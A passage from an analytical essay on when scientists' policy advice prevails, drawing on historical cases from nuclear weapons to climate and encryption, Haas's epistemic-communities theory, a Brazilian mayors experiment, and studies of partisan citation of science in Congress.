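| Atomic bombing of Japan, 1945 | Report and petition inside the project | No | No | Nothing | None | Rejected | Irreversible |
| Civilian control of atomic energy, 1945–46 | Lobbying of Congress | Yes | No | Nothing | Politicians wary of army control | Followed | Still in place |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | General Advisory Committee | Yes | Mostly | Nothing yet | Three of five atomic energy commissioners | Rejected | Never reversed |
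| Nuclear test ban, 1958–63 | PSAC | Yes | No | Seismic estimates, often revised | Two presidents | Partly followed | Still in force |
| Missile defence, 1967–69 | PSAC, then testimony | Yes | Mostly | Simple ways to defeat it | Half the Senate | Rejected | Until the 1972 treaty |
| Supersonic airliner, 1969–71 | Expert panel, then testimony | Yes | Mostly | Noise figures | Conservationists, economists | Followed by Congress | Never reversed |
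| 56-bit encryption standard, 1976–77 | Public criticism | Yes | No | Cost of a key-finding machine | None | Rejected | Until 2000 |
| Space-based missile defence, 1983 | Reviews after the speech | No | Mostly | Gaps in laser power | Few | Rejected | Until 1993 |
| Ozone treaty, 1987 | International assessments | Yes | Mostly | Measurements over Antarctica | DuPont | Followed | Still in force |
| Climate convention, 1990–92 | IPCC | Yes | Mostly | Published estimates | Governments that wanted a treaty | Partly followed | Still in force, but Trump ordered US withdrawal in 2026 |
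| Key escrow and export controls, 1993–2000 | Papers, lawsuits, software | Partly | Mostly | A cheap machine that broke the old standard | Software industry | Followed | Police reopened the dispute in 2014 |
| Zero-yield test ban, 1995 | JASON | Yes | Mostly | Test records, mostly secret | Clinton, other governments | Followed | Still observed, never ratified |
| Endangerment finding, 2009 | Agency staff using published assessments | Yes | Mostly | Published studies | Supreme Court, new president | Followed | Until February 2026 |
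| Scanning of encrypted messages in the EU, 2022–26 | Open letters | Yes | Mostly | Error rates | Technology companies, Germany | Partly followed | Current rules end in April 2028 |
| Repeal of the endangerment finding, 2025–26 | Public comments, Academies' report | Partly | Mostly | Published studies | None in the administration | Rejected | Under appeal |

Counting every "partly" and "mostly" as a yes gives a rough idea of which features went with success:

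| Feature | Advice at least partly followed when present | When absent |
|---|---|---|
| Advice came in time | 9 of 13 | 0 of 2 |
| Most experts agreed | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |
| Others could check a figure or test | 8 of 12 | 1 of 3 |
| Powerful allies | 9 of 11 | 0 of 4 |

Having powerful allies best separates the cases where advice prevailed from those where it did not, but hindsight also distorts this column most, because it is easy to find powerful friends of a cause that won. Agreement among experts seems to matter much less, though that result depends on how one case is classified. Teller, Lawrence and Alvarez wanted the hydrogen bomb, so one could fairly call the physicists of 1949 divided. Advice would then have prevailed in seven of the ten cases where experts agreed and two of the five where they did not. Because the cases are few and all famous, these figures are useful for testing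 explanations but not for estimating an adviser's chances.

### Networks of experts

The best-known theory of expert influence comes from the study of international relations. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, describes "epistemic communities", which are networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a set of policies they want to promote.

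According to Haas, such a network can gain influence when leaders face a problem so complicated that they cannot tell what their own interests require. Leaders often admit this and ask for help only in a crisis. By explaining the problem, the experts influence what the leaders think they want. If members of the network then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their ideas can become routine and outlast the crisis.

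Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the theory to nuclear arms control. No two countries had fought a nuclear war, so leaders based their expectations of one on theories and models. Adler argues that an American network of experts developed these models and theories and played a key role in persuading other countries that arms control made sense.

Haas's theory fits the ABM Treaty well, if private talks between scientists did change Soviet opinion, as Doty believed. It also fits the ozone treaty, which Haas studied himself, and 1958, when the shock of Sputnik had just brought a new group of scientists into the White House.

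The hydrogen bomb decision fits Haas's theory much less well. The General Advisory Committee came close to meeting the definition of an epistemic community, and the Soviet atomic test had just shocked Truman, but he still approved work on the bomb. Haas allows for such defeats, because he accepts that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve and that officials tend to decide on political grounds when experts split into factions. But Teller and his allies were also experts with shared beliefs and a policy to promote, so the theory would have explained a decision in the committee's favor just as easily.

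Reagan in 1983 is another exception, because he was sure about missile defence and did not consult most of his experts. The repeal of the endangerment finding counts against the idea that advice is harder to overrule when the expertise behind it is established in government, because climate research had been part of the government's work for decades.

Haas's contributors tried to measure influence by comparing countries where a network was active with those where it was not, and by following the same government over time. They studied seven groups, two of which, bank regulators and the economists who planned the post-war economy, only resembled epistemic communities. John Ikenberry, who studied the economists, found that experts could agree only on subjects somewhat removed from political conflict. Later researchers were often less systematic. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities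 Twenty Years Later*, complained that most of them had focused narrowly on scientists, usually in single case studies.

The cases suggest that Haas and Adler explain where policy ideas come from better than they explain particular decisions. Johnson ignored the scientists who favoured limiting missile defences, but the idea became part of a treaty five years later.

### Choices already made

A more cynical explanation is that officials decide first and then look for scientists to justify the decision. Primack and von Hippel documented this in the Safeguard debate, when the Pentagon claimed the support of a panel whose members then denied giving it. The Climate Working Group of 2025 and the scientific panel of 1945 are similar cases. The 1945 panel endorsed using the atomic bomb after the Interim Committee had recommended it.

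The explanation fails where a government asked for advice and got an answer it did not want. Nixon commissioned Garwin's panel on the supersonic airliner, rejected its conclusion and kept the report secret. Clinton wanted a test ban in 1995, but JASON's advice went against his own officials' wish to keep very small tests. Eisenhower does not seem to have decided on a test ban before his new committee advised him in 1958.

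Officials who want scientists' support to justify a policy give those scientists some power to withhold it. The Pentagon's panel became useless as an endorsement once two members spoke out, and EPA stopped relying on the Climate Working Group. Neither setback ended the policy, because each administration had other arguments.

### Strong interests

The third explanation, which fits more of the cases than the other two, is that scientists win when powerful companies or agencies want the same thing. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, software companies wanted to export encryption, and technology companies opposed the scanning of encrypted messages. Both test bans came with compensation for the military or the weapons laboratories. Diffie and Hellman lost in 1976 without a powerful company or agency on their side.

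Several cases do not fit this pattern. In 1946 the War Department lost control of atomic energy to civilians. In 1971 Boeing and the White House failed to save the supersonic airliner project. In 2009 EPA issued the endangerment finding over the objections of industry groups. Kennedy's pesticide panel also prevailed, at least on paper, against the Department of Agriculture and the manufacturers.

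In the first three of these, the stronger side could not settle the matter alone, because Congress had to vote or the Supreme Court had already ruled. Scientists could therefore appeal to more people, whose support their opponents could lose. Scientists could still fail, as they did when the Senate approved Safeguard on the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

Interests are also less fixed than this explanation requires. Haas mainly argues that leaders often learn from experts what their interests are. Software companies cared about export rules partly because cryptographers had invented ciphers worth selling. Thatcher promised emission cuts on the day the IPCC's scientists finished their first report, with no obvious commercial reason to do so. If advice helped create the allies who later turned it into policy, treating those allies as a rival explanation gives the experts too little credit.

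### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

These cases don't show what politicians do with research in ordinary circumstances. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested that directly in Brazil, where mayors have real power over local policy and thousands of them can take part in the same experiment.

The researchers worked with a national association of municipalities at its 2016 convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session, in which an instructor explained studies showing that simple reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the towns and asked whether they sent reminders.

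Mayors who chose to attend may have been keener than the rest, so the researchers did not simply compare them with those who stayed away. They compared everyone invited with everyone not invited, and divided by the difference in attendance:

effect of attending = difference in use of reminders ÷ difference in attendance

This gave an increase of 10.3 percentage points, from a base of about 32%. Only about 38% attended, which implies a gap of roughly 4 points between the two whole groups. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

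In a second experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, could give up lottery tickets to learn the results of studies of early childhood programmes. They were willing to pay the equivalent of about $36 on average, and most changed their beliefs when they saw the results, though about a quarter did not. The researchers described each new belief as a mixture:

new belief = (1 − π) × old belief + π × study's result

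Under simple assumptions, an ideal reasoner who gives a study weight π would make π/(1 − π) proportional to the study's size. One American study had about 38 times as many participants as another, but officials' ratio for it was only 5.4 times as high. If an official gave the small study a weight of 10%, the ideal weight for the large one would be about 81%, but the officials' behaviour implies about 38%. A body that assesses thousands of papers may therefore get only a little more attention than a single striking study.

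Hjort and colleagues are cautious about what their findings imply, because reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial. The mayors also heard about the letters from an organisation they trusted, and a plain recommendation without any evidence might have worked equally well.

For security policy, the experiment mainly shows that a lack of information can hold a leader back from a policy nobody opposes. Truman, Johnson and Nixon had the advice but decided against it under pressure from the army, Congress or their own parties. Advice to presidents also can't be tested on a sample as large as the experiment's 1,818. The closest parallel to the experiment in the nuclear cases may be the Berkner panel's proposal to spend much more on seismology, which the government accepted with little resistance.

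### What Congress cites

In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) studied a setting with plenty of opposition, tracing the scientific papers cited in 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 American think tanks with a clear political leaning. Across all these documents, the share citing at least one paper grew from under 20% in 1995 to more than 35% in 2020.

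Committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science in a document as those under Republican control. Differences between committees do not fully explain this gap, because when a committee switched from Republican to Democratic control, it cited an average of 196 more papers over the next two-year Congress. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science in a document as right-leaning ones.

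The two sides also cited different science. Only 5 to 6% of the papers were cited by both sides. When Furnas and colleagues reshuffled the citations at random, to simulate party making no difference, the figure was 12 to 13%. Different agendas do not fully explain this, because the overlap stayed low even between documents with nearly identical titles. For example, two think tank reports on the minimum wage had only one paper in common out of the 62 they cited. The left-leaning report cited research on how the gains are distributed, and the right-leaning one cited research on lost jobs.

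A survey of about 3,500 officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others in politics found a similar gap in trust. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to consider the National Academies "very trustworthy" (61%, compared with 23% of Republicans).

Some research is cited by both parties. A follow-up study, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), found that these papers tend to be older and more prominent among scientists. They are common in economics and health care but scarce on climate. Think tank reports that cite them receive about 37% more citations in other policy documents, though this is only a correlation, and the reports that cite them may simply be better.

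These studies cannot show whether research changed anyone's mind. A committee may cite a paper because it persuaded the members or because it supports what they already thought, and the researchers say they cannot tell which. Most American scientists are Democrats, so they may also produce more research on questions Democrats ask. The studies are also harder to apply to security policy, because secret briefings leave no public citations and most of the nuclear decisions came before 1995.

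The findings bear more on how long advice lasts. If one party trusts a scientific body much more than the other does, a policy based on that body's work is at risk whenever power changes hands. The endangerment finding, which a Democratic administration issued and a Republican one repealed, fits this pattern. So does the 1999 Senate vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which split largely along party lines. However, the endangerment finding survived Trump's first term, when the partisan gap already existed.

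### Comparing international panels

Comparing panels could in principle show whether their design matters. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) compares the IPCC with two other panels. The oldest of the three is the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, created in 1955, which has experts from 31 countries and is funded from the UN's regular budget. It only evaluates evidence, and other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its findings to set safety standards. The newest, a panel on biodiversity founded in 2012, uses the knowledge of Indigenous and local communities as well as published research, and has to raise its own money.

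Velasco and colleagues conclude that panels keep their credibility by leaving regulation to others. They attribute the radiation committee's nearly seven decades of authority to this separation, but they also note the arrangement's drawbacks. The committee cannot consider costs or policy options, leaves out most countries and can be slow to take up new problems.

The conclusion is plausible, but three panels on three subjects cannot establish it. An agency that already sets radiation standards can adopt a new estimate of risk far more easily than governments can replace coal and oil. The comparison also provides little evidence of which policies changed because of the panels' advice. It is more convincing about funding, because the radiation committee's regular budget makes a funding crisis like the IPCC's less likely.

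*Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (Hughes, 2025) presents the opposite case, for involving governments closely, based on more than 40 interviews and Hughes's observation of IPCC meetings. She agrees that officials learn the science by working on the reports, but she also found that politics spread into every part of the panel's work as governments took more interest in it. Rich countries have a less visible advantage because they have usually paid for the staff who support each working group, and those staff have brought their own institution's outlook and contacts.

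### Supported and undecided factors

The evidence best supports the importance of allies. Even allowing for hindsight, no group of scientists in these cases won without a powerful ally. The experiment in Brazil is consistent with this, as information alone seems to have been enough there because the mayors had no strong opponents to overcome.

Advice also affects the details of a policy more reliably than its direction. Clinton already wanted a test ban, and European politicians had already promised to protect encryption. In both cases the scientists mainly influenced the exact terms.

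How long a result lasts seems to depend partly on how many people must agree to undo it. The treaties of 1963 and 1987 are still in force, whereas the testing pause of 1958 lasted three years. But a single president could withdraw the United States from the ABM Treaty. Some rejections were temporary too. Governments moved towards the scientists' position on missile defence after three years, on space lasers after ten and on key length after 23. The technical problems had persisted, but the collapse of the Soviet Union and faster computers also contributed much to these changes.

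It remains unclear whether scientists do better inside government or outside. Advisers inside government got at least part of what they wanted in three of five cases, and outside experts did in three of six. The two groups faced different questions and different opponents, so their similar success rates don't show that working inside or outside government makes no difference.

The value of unanimity is also uncertain, because experts agreed most often in the later cases, when other things had changed as well. The effect of public demonstrations is uncertain for the same reason. The key-breaking machine of 1998, for example, appeared when the software industry was already pressing for looser export controls. Separating the effect of the demonstration from that of industry pressure would require a case in which scientists proved their point just as clearly but no industry stood to gain.
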